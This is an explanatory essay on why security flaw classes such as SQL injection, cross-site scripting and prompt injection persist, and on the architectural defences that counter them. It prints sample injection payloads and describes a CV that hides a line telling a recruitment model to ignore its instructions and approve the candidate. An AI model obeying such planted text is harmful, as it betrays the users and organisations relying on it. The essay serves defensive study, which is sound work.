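# Designing around security flaws that patching never eliminates, from SQL injection to LLM agents

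## Why do some kinds of security flaw survive decades of patching?

A security vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do what its owners meant to forbid, such as reading other people's records or running their own code on a server. A vulnerability that makes the news is usually one mistake in one product, with one fix. A vulnerability class is a family of such flaws that share a root cause. The American non-profit MITRE keeps the standard catalogue of these root causes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which listed 956 of them in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

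Patching means finding and fixing flaws one at a time. An architectural response changes languages, interfaces, system structure or hardware to prevent a whole class of flaw or limit its damage. Suppose a shop's login page builds its database query carelessly. Rewriting that query would be a patch, while replacing the database interface with one that rejects queries built that way would be an architectural response that also covers pages written later.

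Patching alone has not eliminated the common classes of security flaw. In 2007, MITRE described 13 "unforgivable" kinds of flaw. *Categorically Unsafe Software*, written by Lord, Cable and Zabierek for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, compares that document with MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023), which identifies 15 weaknesses that appeared in every annual Top 25 from 2019 to 2023. It finds that most of the 13 were still there in 2023, in one form or another. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second, and two kinds of memory error fifth and seventh.

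Rankings are a fairly weak measure because some class of flaw always comes first, however rare it has become. MITRE (2025) notes that several classes may have dropped down the latest list because the counting method changed. The lists also pool the whole industry, so a class can rank near the top even if one company has almost eliminated it. Data on real attacks supports the same broad picture, though reports differ on which weaknesses the main figure covers. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of its entries belong to the "stubborn" weaknesses. Lagonsin's *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (2026) applies the same figure to the "unforgivable" list of 2007. Either way, about two in five of the flaws in the catalogue are of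 kinds that the industry has understood for years.

### Four old classes and a newer one

SQL injection affects programs that build database commands by pasting a visitor's input into the command's text. These commands are written in a language called SQL, so an attacker can enter SQL as input and the database will run it.

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into a trusted website's page, for instance through a comment that the site displays without neutralising the script. The victim's browser runs the script as part of the site, so the script can read or change whatever the victim could.

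Memory corruption mostly affects programs written in C and C++. These languages leave the programmer to manage memory, so a program can write past the end of a buffer or keep using memory it has already released. An attacker who controls the data in that memory can often take over the program.

Speculative-execution leaks occur because processors predict which instructions will be needed next, run them early, and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work still leaves traces, for example in the data caches, that an attacker can use to recover secrets.

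Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM) follow an attacker's instructions. It is called "indirect" when the text arrives in content the model reads while working, such as a web page. Prompt injection can do the most harm in LLM agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a shell.

### Operations that are safe only on a condition

*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), by Google security engineer Christoph Kern, gives the most developed account of why such classes of flaw persist. It starts from the safety precondition, a condition that must hold for an operation to be safe when it runs. Reading element *i* of an array is safe if *i* lies within the array. Following a pointer (a stored memory address) is safe if the memory at that address still belongs to the object the program expects. Running a database query is safe if no untrusted text has got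 into the query's wording. Kern calls an operation risky when the programmer is responsible for ensuring that its precondition holds.

The condition is hard to check because it often depends on distant code. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) describes a developer fixing a memory leak in a large C++ program. The developer adds a statement to release objects that were never being released, assuming that nothing will use them again. Code elsewhere, which the developer may never have seen, later follows a pointer to one of those objects. The program now has a "use-after-free" flaw in a place that nobody edited. A standard C coding guide tells programmers not to access freed memory. The rule is correct but not much help, since neither piece of code shows on its own whether the program obeys it.

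Database queries are harder to check than array accesses. A program can compare an index with the length of an array, but an ordinary string doesn't record where its characters came from, so the program has nothing to check when it runs the query. A function that pastes its argument into a query also inherits the query's precondition, and so may every function that calls it. One risky call deep in a program can create dozens of places where programmers have to think about injection.

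A check can fail even when it is right next to the operation it protects. Kern gives a short C function that adds two non-negative numbers, checks that the sum is not negative and is below the length of an array, and then reads the array at that position. In C, a sum too large for its type is "undefined behaviour", which lets the compiler assume that it never happens. That assumption makes the test for a negative sum redundant, so the widely used compiler gcc deletes it. Two large enough inputs then make the program read outside the array, even though the source code includes a check to prevent this.

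So developers have to be, in Kern's words, "careful every single time", and a large web application can have hundreds of places where data reaches a sink, an operation where bad data does harm. MITRE's page on stubborn weaknesses calls for more focused training of developers as well as better design. But Kern thinks training cannot solve the problem, because experienced people who understand these flaws still introduce them. The persistence of these classes of flaw favours Kern's view, though we cannot tell from the rankings how many flaws there would have been without training.

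Testing is limited in a different way because it only samples a program's possible runs. One run can show that a program does something, but showing that it never does something means accounting for every possible run, including runs on inputs chosen by an attacker. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1970, testing can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs, takes a much bigger sample but still doesn't cover every run. Many bug-finding tools are also too slow to run before a change enters the shared codebase, and running them afterwards doesn't slow the arrival of new flaws.

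Kern proposes taking risky operations out of ordinary code. A small module wraps each operation, ensures that its precondition holds, and gives the rest of the program an interface with no preconditions. Sometimes a runtime check is enough. For example, it can make a bad array index cause an error or a crash instead of a security hole. Where no check is possible, as with queries, the module can require a special type whose values can only be constructed safely. Kern says this protects well-meaning developers from their own mistakes but does not guarantee protection against a programmer who sets out to defeat it.

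### An illustrative calculation

Even careful review can leave a codebase open to attack. Suppose a codebase uses a risky interface 10,000 times, developers misuse it 1% of the time, and reviewers, testers and outside researchers together find 95% of the mistakes. If developers fix the 95 mistakes found, five of the original 100 remain, and an attacker needs only one of them.

In general the expected number of surviving flaws is

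*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*),

where *N* is the number of risky uses, *p* the share that developers get wrong and *d* the share of mistakes that somebody finds. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that none survives in the example is about 0.7%. For even odds of a clean codebase, the searchers would have to find roughly 99.3% of the mistakes. Meanwhile the code grows. Another 2,000 uses a year, at the same rates, add one more surviving flaw each year, so the team has to dig out one of the old survivors annually just to stand still.

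Training lowers *p* and patching raises *d*, while Kern's remedy reduces *N*. If all 10,000 uses go through a wrapper that contains only 20 risky calls, the same error rates leave an expected 0.01 flaws. This somewhat overstates the wrapper's benefit, because a mistake inside it could expose every caller at once, but specialists can read 20 calls very closely. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally easy to find, although the five flaws left without the wrapper are probably the obscure ones, which gives defenders some time.

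### Where the account does not fit

Kern's explanation fits SQL injection, cross-site scripting and memory corruption, but it fits speculative-execution leaks and prompt injection poorly, because those come from how the processor or the model works and can exist even if no developer made a mistake.

MITRE lists speculative leaks under *CWE-1420*. According to the copy of that entry in CVE Find's *CWE-1420 Detail* (2024), the weakness can enter during architecture and design, when a processor uses speculation or similar techniques. An application can check every array index correctly and still leak data, because the processor may run ahead of the check. The leak therefore survives even when *p* in the calculation is zero.

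David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. It is hard to say which call the developer misused, since the product's purpose is to give CVs to the model. David C attributes the prompt injection problem to current models, which enforce no boundary between instructions and data. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* instead places the fault in how the product constructs its prompts, and its title suggests that the input can be properly neutralised. David C doubts this, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

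### Preventing, hardening, limiting

An application's developers may be unable to prevent a flaw in a component they cannot rewrite. It then becomes important to be clear about whether a defence is meant to prevent the flaw, make it harder to exploit, or limit the damage when somebody exploits it.

Prevention means that the harmful operation cannot happen, whatever the input. A proof can support such a claim, and so can years of use with almost no new flaws of that class. Other defences make a flaw harder to exploit but leave the attack possible. David C includes among these the techniques for marking off the untrusted parts of a prompt, which make a model less likely to obey those parts. Test results for these techniques apply only to the attacks the testers tried, and attackers can keep trying. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20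 attempts has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

Limiting damage starts by assuming that the attack works. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger's email may still fool the model, but the model then has no powers that the stranger lacked. A sandbox, which restricts what the code inside it can read, write or call, also limits damage without reducing the number of flaws.

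Several older ideas from computer security recur in designs of all three sorts.

Privilege separation splits a system so that the parts handling untrusted input have few privileges. For example, a mail program might open attachments in a separate process that can't access the network or the address book.

Taint tracking labels data by origin and carries the labels along as the program uses the data. The labels don't block anything on their own, so designers pair them with information-flow control, a set of rules about what labelled data may influence and where it may go. For example, a rule might prevent web page text from determining who receives an email.

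A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants specific rights to it, such as permission to read a particular file. Capabilities are an old answer to the confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks.

A reference monitor is a small trusted component that checks every access or action against a policy. It must check all of them, because a single route around the monitor would let an attacker bypass the policy.

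The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must be correct for its security to hold. Every design has one, including Kern's wrappers, and it can be larger than it looks. In Java, for example, a feature called reflection lets outside code alter a module's private data, which can break guarantees the module was carefully designed to provide. In the calculation above, the trusted computing base would include the whole module around the 20 risky calls, the compiler that keeps other code out of it, and the processor that runs them both.

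## How was SQL injection designed out, and why does it persist elsewhere?

A password-reset page shows how SQL injection works. The site emails the user a link containing a long random token. When the user follows the link and picks a new password, the server updates the database row that holds that token. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) gives an example in which the server builds the command by joining strings, roughly like this (`hash` is a scrambled form of the new password):

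```
"UPDATE users SET pw_hash = '" + hash + "' WHERE reset_token = '" + token + "'"
```

An ordinary token produces a command that changes one user's row. Suppose an attacker sends `' or username='admin` as the token. The database then receives this:

```
UPDATE users SET pw_hash = '...' WHERE reset_token = '' or username='admin'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the string that the developer began, so the rest of the input becomes a second condition. The administrator's row meets that condition, so the attacker has set the administrator's password.

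SQL injection has been publicly known since the 1990s. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an article in issue 54 of the hacker magazine *Phrack*, described flaws in web software for Microsoft's Windows NT, most of them previously unpublished. David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, by which time many websites used SQL and few had dealt with the risk.

### Why cleaning the input left gaps

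Many developers kept building queries by joining strings but tried to make the input harmless first, for example by escaping it. Escaping doubles each quotation mark, or puts a marker in front of it, so that the database reads it as an ordinary character. This would stop the attack above, but it doesn't protect numeric values, because SQL doesn't put quotation marks around them. If a page builds `WHERE id = ` followed by the visitor's input, then `5 or 1=1` selects every row and contains no character that needs escaping. The right way to escape also depends on the database product and the text encoding. And a program that escapes text when storing it may later read it back and paste it unescaped into another query.

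Blocklists reject input that contains suspicious characters or words. Blocking apostrophes also rejects legitimate names like O'Brien. Blocking `or 1=1` does not stop `or 2>1`, and SQL has too many ways to write the same condition for a list to cover them all.

A web application firewall applies similar rules to requests before they reach the application. An operator can install one without changing the code, which helps when a patch is still days away. But the firewall has access only to the request, not to the query the application will build from it. The text `' or username='admin` is an attack when submitted to the reset page but legitimate in a post on a programming forum. To avoid blocking ordinary visitors, operators have to loosen the rules, and attackers then look for attacks that the rules allow.

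### Parsing first, values afterwards

A parameterised query keeps the command and the values apart. The developer writes the command with placeholders:

```
UPDATE users SET pw_hash = ? WHERE reset_token = ?
```

The database parses this text before any input arrives. It breaks the text into words and symbols and builds a tree from them according to SQL's grammar. The tree describes an update to the table `users` that sets one column to the first value in rows where `reset_token` equals the second. The database checks that the table and columns exist and works out how to find the rows. Then it puts each of the two values in its place in the tree, a step called binding.

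If the second value is `' or username='admin`, the database looks for a row whose token is exactly that string, quotation marks included, and finds none. The input cannot add a condition because the database has already parsed the query.

Some client libraries only imitate parameterized queries. They insert escaped values into the query text and send the database a single string, so the protection depends on the library escaping those values correctly. When the database binds the values, no input can change the query's structure.

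### Why the safe interface was not enough

Developers have had parameterised queries for decades, but the functions that accept them usually also accept queries with a visitor's input pasted in. Kern illustrates this with Go's standard database library, whose `Query` method takes the command as an ordinary string, followed by any values to bind. The string can contain placeholders or the input itself. Both versions compile, and both can give the right answer when the input is harmless. A developer can even mix the two in one query, binding two values that obviously come from the visitor and pasting in a third that looked internal.

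If a company only tells programmers to use bound parameters, the safety of each query still depends on the programmer who writes it. Google's engineers point out in their book that reviewers would have to read all the application code to check that people followed the rule.

### Google's TrustedSqlString

In 2013 Google began redesigning the query interfaces of Spanner and F1, two large databases behind many of its products. According to *An Overview of Google's Commitment to Secure by Design* (2024), Google's own account of the work, these interfaces no longer accept a plain string, only a `TrustedSqlString`, a custom type that wraps a string.

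The redesign depends on a stricter safety condition that a tool can check. Kern requires every piece of a query's text to come from the developer, for instance as a string literal, which is text written in quotation marks in the source code. The original condition, that the query "has been built safely", is too vague for a compiler to check. The stricter condition rules out some harmless queries and leaves binding as the normal way to include a visitor's input.

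The type's constructors enforce the rule. A developer builds a query by appending pieces, and the append function accepts only constants fixed at compile time. In Go, the function's argument has a private string type that code outside the module cannot name. The compiler automatically converts a literal to that type but not an ordinary string variable, so `AppendLiteral("foo")` compiles and `AppendLiteral(foo)` does not. In Java, an extra compiler check enforces the same restriction.

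The argument that no `TrustedSqlString` contains outside text is an informal induction, which assumes that the compiler and the expert-written constructors are correct. An empty query contains no outside text, appending a literal adds none, and the constructors offer no other way to make a `TrustedSqlString`. Programs can still assemble queries while running, for example by appending ` AND colour = ?` only if a shopper has picked a colour.

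If a developer pastes in a visitor's input anyway, the program doesn't build. Google's engineers found that developers accepted such interfaces much more readily when the error appeared quickly and was easy to fix, even if nobody could show that the old code was insecure.

A determined programmer could bypass the type. Kern describes a function that looks up each character of a hostile string in a table of one-character literals and appends the matching literals one at a time, which turns any input into a `TrustedSqlString`. Kern says this has not been a significant problem at Google, because such code is so plainly inappropriate that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it.

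Some programs have to run queries that no developer wrote, such as a data-analysis tool that runs whatever SQL its user types. For these cases Google keeps a separate package, `unsafequery`, which developers can use only with a security engineer's approval. Only a small fraction of Google's queries need it. Engineers take turns reviewing these requests, along with requests for other restricted interfaces. One engineer at a time, working part-time, handles them for hundreds to thousands of developers.

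Existing code was harder to deal with than new code. The book recommends adding the new query function next to the old one and letting only the old one's current callers keep using it. Engineers then switch code under active development to the new function as they rewrite it, and convert the last callers by hand. This only works for an organisation that can read and change all of an application's source code. Google can, because most of its code sits in one shared repository with central tools for building and reviewing it.

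### A decade without a reported flaw

Google stated in 2024 that it had seen no SQL injection vulnerabilities over the past decade in the hundreds of applications that use these databases. Kern wrote in 2025 that none had been reported for more than a decade. Both figures come from Google and cover applications that use the redesigned interfaces in a single shared repository. Google gives no count for the years before 2013, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the reduction was.

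Finding no such flaws in ten years still limits how high the discovery rate could plausibly be. If people found them at random at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of finding none in ten years would be e^(−10*r*). That chance falls below 5% once *r* exceeds about 0.3, so a rate much above one discovery every three years, across all those applications together, would be hard to reconcile with the record. There could still be flaws that nobody has noticed. The compile-time check partly addresses this because it applies to every query, whether or not anyone is looking for flaws.

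### Rare in websites, common in the records

David C writes that SQL injection has become rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and methods. Yet it ranked second in MITRE's 2025 Top 25 list of software weaknesses, up from third the year before. That list was still the latest edition in September 2026.

The two statements measure different things. MITRE scores each weakness by its number of CVE records (entries in the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities) and their average severity, not by how many websites have the flaw. Each record describes a flaw in a product, so a flaw in a plug-in that runs on 50 sites counts as much as one in a plug-in that runs on five million. A flaw in a website that a company built for its own use often gets no record.

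The number of SQL injection records is growing. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) covers 39,080 vulnerability records, and its count for SQL injection is almost 1,000 higher than in the previous year's list. In mid-2026, GCVE's *CWE-89*, a page in a public vulnerability database, showed a running total of 28,932 SQL injection records.

More records don't necessarily mean worse code, because the number also depends on who is looking for flaws. Jerry Gamblin's analysis of the records issued in 2025, reported by The Stack, found that Patchstack and Wordfence, two firms that specialise in plug-ins for the website software WordPress, had become leading sources. Patchstack alone assigned 7,007 records, for flaws of all kinds, far more than Microsoft or Google. Gamblin attributes this to intense scrutiny of plug-ins. jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) explains that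 the totals can also include duplicates, withdrawn entries and bugs that aren't vulnerabilities.

So SQL injection could well be rare on a typical website and still common across the many small products that researchers now search. This is the most likely way to reconcile the two statements, though David C gives no figures for "rarely".

Attackers use few of the recorded flaws. MITRE's 2025 list links SQL injection to four flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, out of roughly 180 of all kinds from the same period. But a single flaw can do serious damage. According to a 2023 advisory from the FBI and CISA, the Clop ransomware gang began exploiting a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software product that organisations use to exchange files, on 27 May 2023. The gang used the flaw to install a web shell, a hidden page through which an attacker can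 control a server.

Progress disclosed the flaw, which has a single CVE number, on 31 May and released a patch the same day, four days after the attacks began. TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations* reports that the security company Emsisoft later counted 2,095 organisations and 62,054,613 people affected.

Attackers still exploit SQL injection flaws. In August 2026 CISA added one in Metabase, a data-analysis product, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. According to SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), attackers without an account could use the flaw to gain administrator access and take sensitive data. Metabase's cloud customers got the patch automatically, but those running their own copies had to install it themselves.

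### What parameters cannot carry

A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, a column name or a sort direction. Those are part of the command's structure, which the database parses before any values arrive. If a developer writes `ORDER BY ?` and binds the word `price`, a database that accepts the query will sort every row by the same text, "price", instead of by the price column. Developers who want visitors to choose the sort order are therefore tempted to go back to joining strings.

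FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program, had a critical SQL injection flaw in versions before 2025.81, according to GCVE. Those versions inserted a user's sort parameter directly into the `ORDER BY` clause, so anyone with a login for the program's API, the interface other software uses to connect to it, could run their own SQL.

A safer program lets the visitor choose from a fixed list. The visitor's browser sends "cheapest", and the program looks that up and appends ` ORDER BY price ASC`, which the developer wrote in advance. This works with `TrustedSqlString` because every clause on the list is a literal. The character-by-character trick that Kern warns about uses the same mechanism, but its table holds an alphabet instead of a few complete clauses. The type checker accepts both, so avoiding the trick depends on the developer's good faith. Names that don't exist until the program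 runs, such as a separate table for each new customer, need a reviewed exception or a different database layout.

### The conditions for success

SQL has a formal grammar, so "the input did not change the command" has an exact meaning: the parser builds the same tree whatever the input values are. Without that exact definition, a compiler could not help protect the property.

The boundary between commands and data must also hold inside the database. A stored procedure, which is a program kept in the database, can paste a safely bound value into the text of a new command and run that command. This makes injection possible again, even though the application bound the value correctly.

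Someone must also be able to remove the unsafe interface. According to Help Net Security, CISA's 2026 review attributes the survival of such old flaws to organisational culture and slow adoption of secure design, not to technical difficulty. MOVEit fits that description fairly well, since parameterised queries were long established by 2023 and Progress controlled the product's code. WordPress is a harder case because thousands of independent authors write plug-ins that use its database interface, which supports placeholders but also accepts plain strings. Removing the plain-string option would break plug-ins that rely on it, including those whose queries are safe.

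## Why did filtering fail against cross-site scripting, and what worked instead?

A script's powers in a browser depend on the page it runs in, not on who wrote it. A script on a webmail page can read the messages shown there and send requests to the mail server, which treats them as coming from the logged-in user. Browsers stop scripts on other sites from doing this. An attacker who gets a script into the webmail page doesn't need the user's password. Google describes this as full control over the user's session.

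Cross-site scripting (XSS) comes in three forms. In a stored attack, the attacker saves the script on the site, for instance in a comment, and the site sends it to everyone who views the page it appears on. In a reflected attack, the script travels in the victim's own request. For example, if a search page repeats the search term, the attacker can persuade the victim to follow a link whose search term is a script.

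DOM-based attacks exploit the site's own JavaScript. The DOM (document object model) is the browser's working copy of a page, which scripts can change. A script might take the text after the `#` in the page's address and assign it to `innerHTML`, a property that treats a string as HTML. Browsers don't send that part of the address to the server, so the page can be vulnerable even if the server's code has no flaws. In *Trusted Types*, a report on Google's work against these attacks, Kotowicz (2021) counts around 60 such sinks in browsers and says that DOM-based flaws consistently made up more than half of the XSS reported to Google's bug bounty.

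### One string in four places

Suppose a site lets users enter a web address in their profile, and somebody enters this:

```
javascript:alert('+alert(1)+')
```

The `alert` function opens a pop-up, which testers use as a harmless stand-in for an attack. The site puts the string in four places, marked here as `VALUE`:

```
<p>VALUE</p>
<input value="VALUE">
<a href="VALUE">My site</a>
<button onclick="visit('VALUE')">Visit</button>
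```

In the paragraph and the input box, visitors see only an odd piece of text. In the link, `javascript:` makes the browser run the rest of the value as code when somebody clicks. In the button, the first quotation mark in the value ends the developer's string, so a click runs `alert(1)`.

HTML escaping replaces characters such as `<` and quotation marks with codes, so `'` becomes `&#39;`. This works in the paragraph and the input box, where it would neutralise a value containing `<script>`. It doesn't protect the link or the button, because the browser turns the codes back into characters before it follows the link or runs the button's code. The link needs a check that the address begins with `http:` or `https:`. The button needs JavaScript escaping, which puts a backslash before the quotation mark, and then HTML escaping. Browsers don't decode HTML codes inside a `<script>` block, so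 HTML escaping there would turn O'Brien into `O&#39;Brien`.

SQL injection is easier to prevent than cross-site scripting because a database can parse a query before the values arrive. Google's engineers point out that HTML has no equivalent of bound parameters. The server sends the page as one text, and the browser parses it with the outside data already mixed in. Some applications also have to accept HTML from strangers. For example, a webmail service that escaped everything would show its users raw tags instead of formatted messages. Such applications need a sanitiser, a program that parses the HTML and removes whatever could run as code.

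### Filters in the browser

Browser makers tried to catch the attacks that websites let through. Chrome's filter, the XSS Auditor, dates from 2010, according to Acunetix's *XSS Auditor*, and Microsoft had a similar one. The Auditor compared each request with the page that came back. If a script in the page also appeared in the request, Chrome disabled the script or refused to load the page. Chromium's *XSS Auditor* notes that the filter was not designed to stop stored or DOM-based attacks.

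The Auditor missed even some reflected attacks. An old bug report to WebKit, the project behind Safari's browser engine, describes a page that pasted part of its address into a JavaScript string. The tester sent `2"; alert(document.cookie); var a="1`, which contains no HTML tags. Safari 5.1.7, which used the same Auditor as Chrome, ran the script. The tester suggested that the Auditor consider the context in which the text appeared, something website developers had been failing to do.

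Google later surveyed three months of internal XSS bugs that had triggered the XSS Auditor and found a way to bypass it in every case. Eduardo Vela Nava, a Google security engineer quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019), said it was hard to explain to developers why they should fix a bug when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack.

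The Auditor also created a new flaw. To find out whether a victim's page contains the script `var isAdmin = true`, an attacker could put that text in a link to the page. If the Auditor reacted, the attacker knew the page contained the script. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Sepez, 2019) listed such leaks among the reasons for dropping the Auditor, along with the bypasses and the legitimate sites it broke. Chrome disabled it in August 2019. Microsoft had already removed its filter from Edge in 2018. Safari's developers followed in 2021, and *Intent to Remove* (Fulgham, 2021) called the remaining benefit "small (perhaps nonexistent)".

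Many sites still send the header that used to control the filters. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, requested the home pages of a million popular sites and found the header in 163,114 of the 819,002 responses.

### Templates that escape by context

A template is a page with gaps for a program to fill. Google's template system parses the HTML around each gap to work out the context, then escapes the value to suit. A developer could write the same variable in all four places above, and the system would escape it appropriately for each. It does this when it produces the page, often on the server, and can't protect HTML that a developer assembles elsewhere by joining strings.

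Escaping is not enough for some gaps in a template. If an outsider supplies the address from which a page loads a script, even a well-formed address can lead to the attacker's script. Google's templates accept only a `TrustedResourceUrl` there, not an ordinary string. A developer can make a `TrustedResourceUrl` from a constant in the source code.

### Safe HTML types

`TrustedResourceUrl` belongs to a family of types that extend the idea of typed query strings to web pages. A `SafeHtml` value is safe as the content of an HTML element, and a `SafeUrl` is safe as a link. The types are separate because a string can be safe as text but dangerous as a link. Only approved constructors, including the template system and a sanitiser, can make these values. The sanitiser can turn even a stranger's formatted email into `SafeHtml`. Google generates many of the constructors, in several languages, from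 one file that lists HTML elements and the type each attribute requires.

Google enforces the types mainly when it compiles a program, so it misses code that its compilers and checks don't cover. Kotowicz found such gaps inside Google, including code built in non-standard ways, old libraries, and sinks so rarely used that nobody had written a check for them. The types also depend on their constructors being correct. If the sanitiser wrongly accepts an attacker's HTML, it produces a `SafeHtml` value with a script in it.

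### Content Security Policy and its measured failure

Content Security Policy (CSP) is meant for cases where an attacker's text has already got into the page. The site sends a policy along with the page, and the browser blocks scripts that the policy doesn't allow. Mozilla led work on the standard, which began in 2009, according to its *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026). A traditional policy lists the domains the page may load scripts from and forbids scripts written directly into the page ("inline" scripts). If an attacker injects a tag that loads a script from `evil.example`, the browser blocks the script because that domain isn't on the list.

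Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two other Google engineers tested how well this worked in practice in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016). They extracted every Content Security Policy from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages on a billion hostnames, all crawled within roughly 20 days. About 1.7 million hostnames had a policy. A million of those ran one of five e-commerce applications, so the engineers counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011. They then checked these automatically for four mistakes: allowing inline scripts, failing to restrict plug-ins, allowing scripts from anywhere, and listing a domain that hosts something an attacker can exploit.

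| Policies | Number | Share an attacker could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Enforced policies meant to stop XSS | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| Those with no obviously unsafe setting | 2,437 | 51.05% |

The most common mistake was using the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which permits inline scripts and so removes most of the protection. It appeared, with nothing to offset it, in 87.63% of the enforced policies meant to stop XSS. Site owners used it because most sites had inline scripts and would otherwise have had to rewrite their pages.

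Even the careful policies often failed because of the domains they listed. Many domains offer data through JSONP, an old technique in which a page requests a script and names in the address a function for the script to call with the data. An attacker can replace the function's name with code, and the listed domain will send that code back as a script. JSONP doesn't harm the domain that offers it, so the domain's owner has no reason to remove it. Of the 15 domains that policies listed most often, 14 hosted either JSONP or a copy of AngularJS, a library that runs expressions it finds in a page's HTML. Two of the 14 helped an attacker only if the policy also allowed `eval`, a function that runs a string as code. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the engineers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length.

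These figures measure whether a policy would stop an attacker who had already found an injection flaw, not whether anybody attacked the sites. The automated checks covered only a few bypass techniques and probably missed others, although some of the bypasses relied on Flash, which browsers no longer run. The engineers were also arguing for a replacement they had designed.

Their own company, Google, had similar trouble with a list-based policy it gave Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users, in February 2015. Its developers had to make five major changes to the policy that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long paths and still included a JSONP address that allowed attackers to bypass it. A list can also become insecure without any change to the site. Roth, Barron and colleagues, who traced the policies of 10,000 highly ranked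 domains through the Internet Archive, found that attackers could bypass some seemingly secure lists through domains that had expired or that the site owner had mistyped.

### A random value for each script

Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended approving individual scripts instead of domains. The server generates a nonce, an unguessable value that it uses for one response only, and puts it both in the policy and on each script it intends to run:

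```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k7Qx...' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'

<script nonce="k7Qx..." src="/app.js"></script>
```

The browser runs only scripts with the matching nonce, which an attacker who injects a script tag can't guess. The engineers also proposed the keyword `strict-dynamic`, which lets an approved script load further scripts, so a library that adds its own components keeps working. Google Maps Activities switched to this approach without rewriting any code, and its policy had needed no changes by the time of the study.

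Nonces leave several gaps. If the attacker's text is inserted into a script that already has the nonce, it runs. If a trusted script builds another script's URL from the attacker's text, `strict-dynamic` lets the browser load that script, whereas a list of allowed domains might have blocked it. If a server reuses a nonce, attackers may be able to copy it. Nonces also don't stop an injected form from sending a password to the attacker, because the form needs no script.

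Kotowicz argues that CSP is also a poor fit for DOM-based attacks, because the vulnerable data flow is often one the site's developers intended. Kotowicz cites research in which 70% of the web applications tested used `eval` in their own code and 78% used it through third-party code. These applications' policies therefore have to allow `eval`.

### Trusted Types

Trusted Types moves the check from the compiler into the browser. Once a site turns it on through a CSP header, `innerHTML` and the other sinks reject plain strings and accept only typed values created by policies, which are functions the site's developers write. For example, a policy might run a string through a sanitiser and return the result as a trusted value. The browser checks values at the sink while the page is running, so the check also covers third-party libraries that never went through the site's compiler. Reviewers can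 concentrate on the policies instead of reading the whole application.

By mid-2021, more than 130 Google services enforced Trusted Types, and Kotowicz reported no DOM-based XSS in any application that had switched, though none had used it for more than two years. Kotowicz also examined confirmed DOM-based flaws that outside researchers had reported to Google, and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61% of them. The rest came from faulty sanitisers, AngularJS's own template system, and old code that Google had exempted from the check.

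Security researcher Bentkowski, quoted in PortSwigger's *Internal deployment has nullified elusive, complex threat since 2019*, similarly warns that a Trusted Types policy may contain a mistake or rely on a sanitiser that attackers can bypass. A newly added library could also define its own careless policy unless the site restricts who may create policies. In 2021 Google relied on static analysis to prevent that. Trusted Types does not cover scripts that the server puts into the HTML, so sites still need safe templates and nonces.

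How much work it takes to switch depends mostly on libraries. In Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, which runs on web technology and has nearly a million lines of code, a scanning tool found 108 places that broke the rules, and 75% were trivial to fix. At Google, 53 of the 88 problems that Kotowicz lists were in Google's own shared libraries, where one fix helps every application that uses the library.

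### Few sites use the strict versions

About a fifth of popular websites now have some form of CSP, but few have a strict one. These are Helme's counts from June 2026:

| Feature | Sites | Share of sites with CSP |
|---|---|---|
| Any CSP | 170,057 | 100% |
| `unsafe-inline` | 79,464 | 46.8% |
| Nonces | 41,936 | 24.7% |
| `strict-dynamic` | 2,774 | 1.6% |
| Trusted Types | 318 | 0.2% |

HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of its 2025 survey of the web, gives a similar overall figure of 21.9% of sites. Among policies that restrict scripts, it found `unsafe-inline` in 92%, nonces in about 20% and `strict-dynamic` in about 10%. The figures for `unsafe-inline` and `strict-dynamic` are higher than Helme's, partly because the chapter excludes policies that don't restrict scripts, but the figure for nonces is a little lower. Both surveys' `unsafe-inline` figures somewhat overstate the problem,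 because modern browsers ignore that keyword when a nonce is present and some sites keep it only for old browsers.

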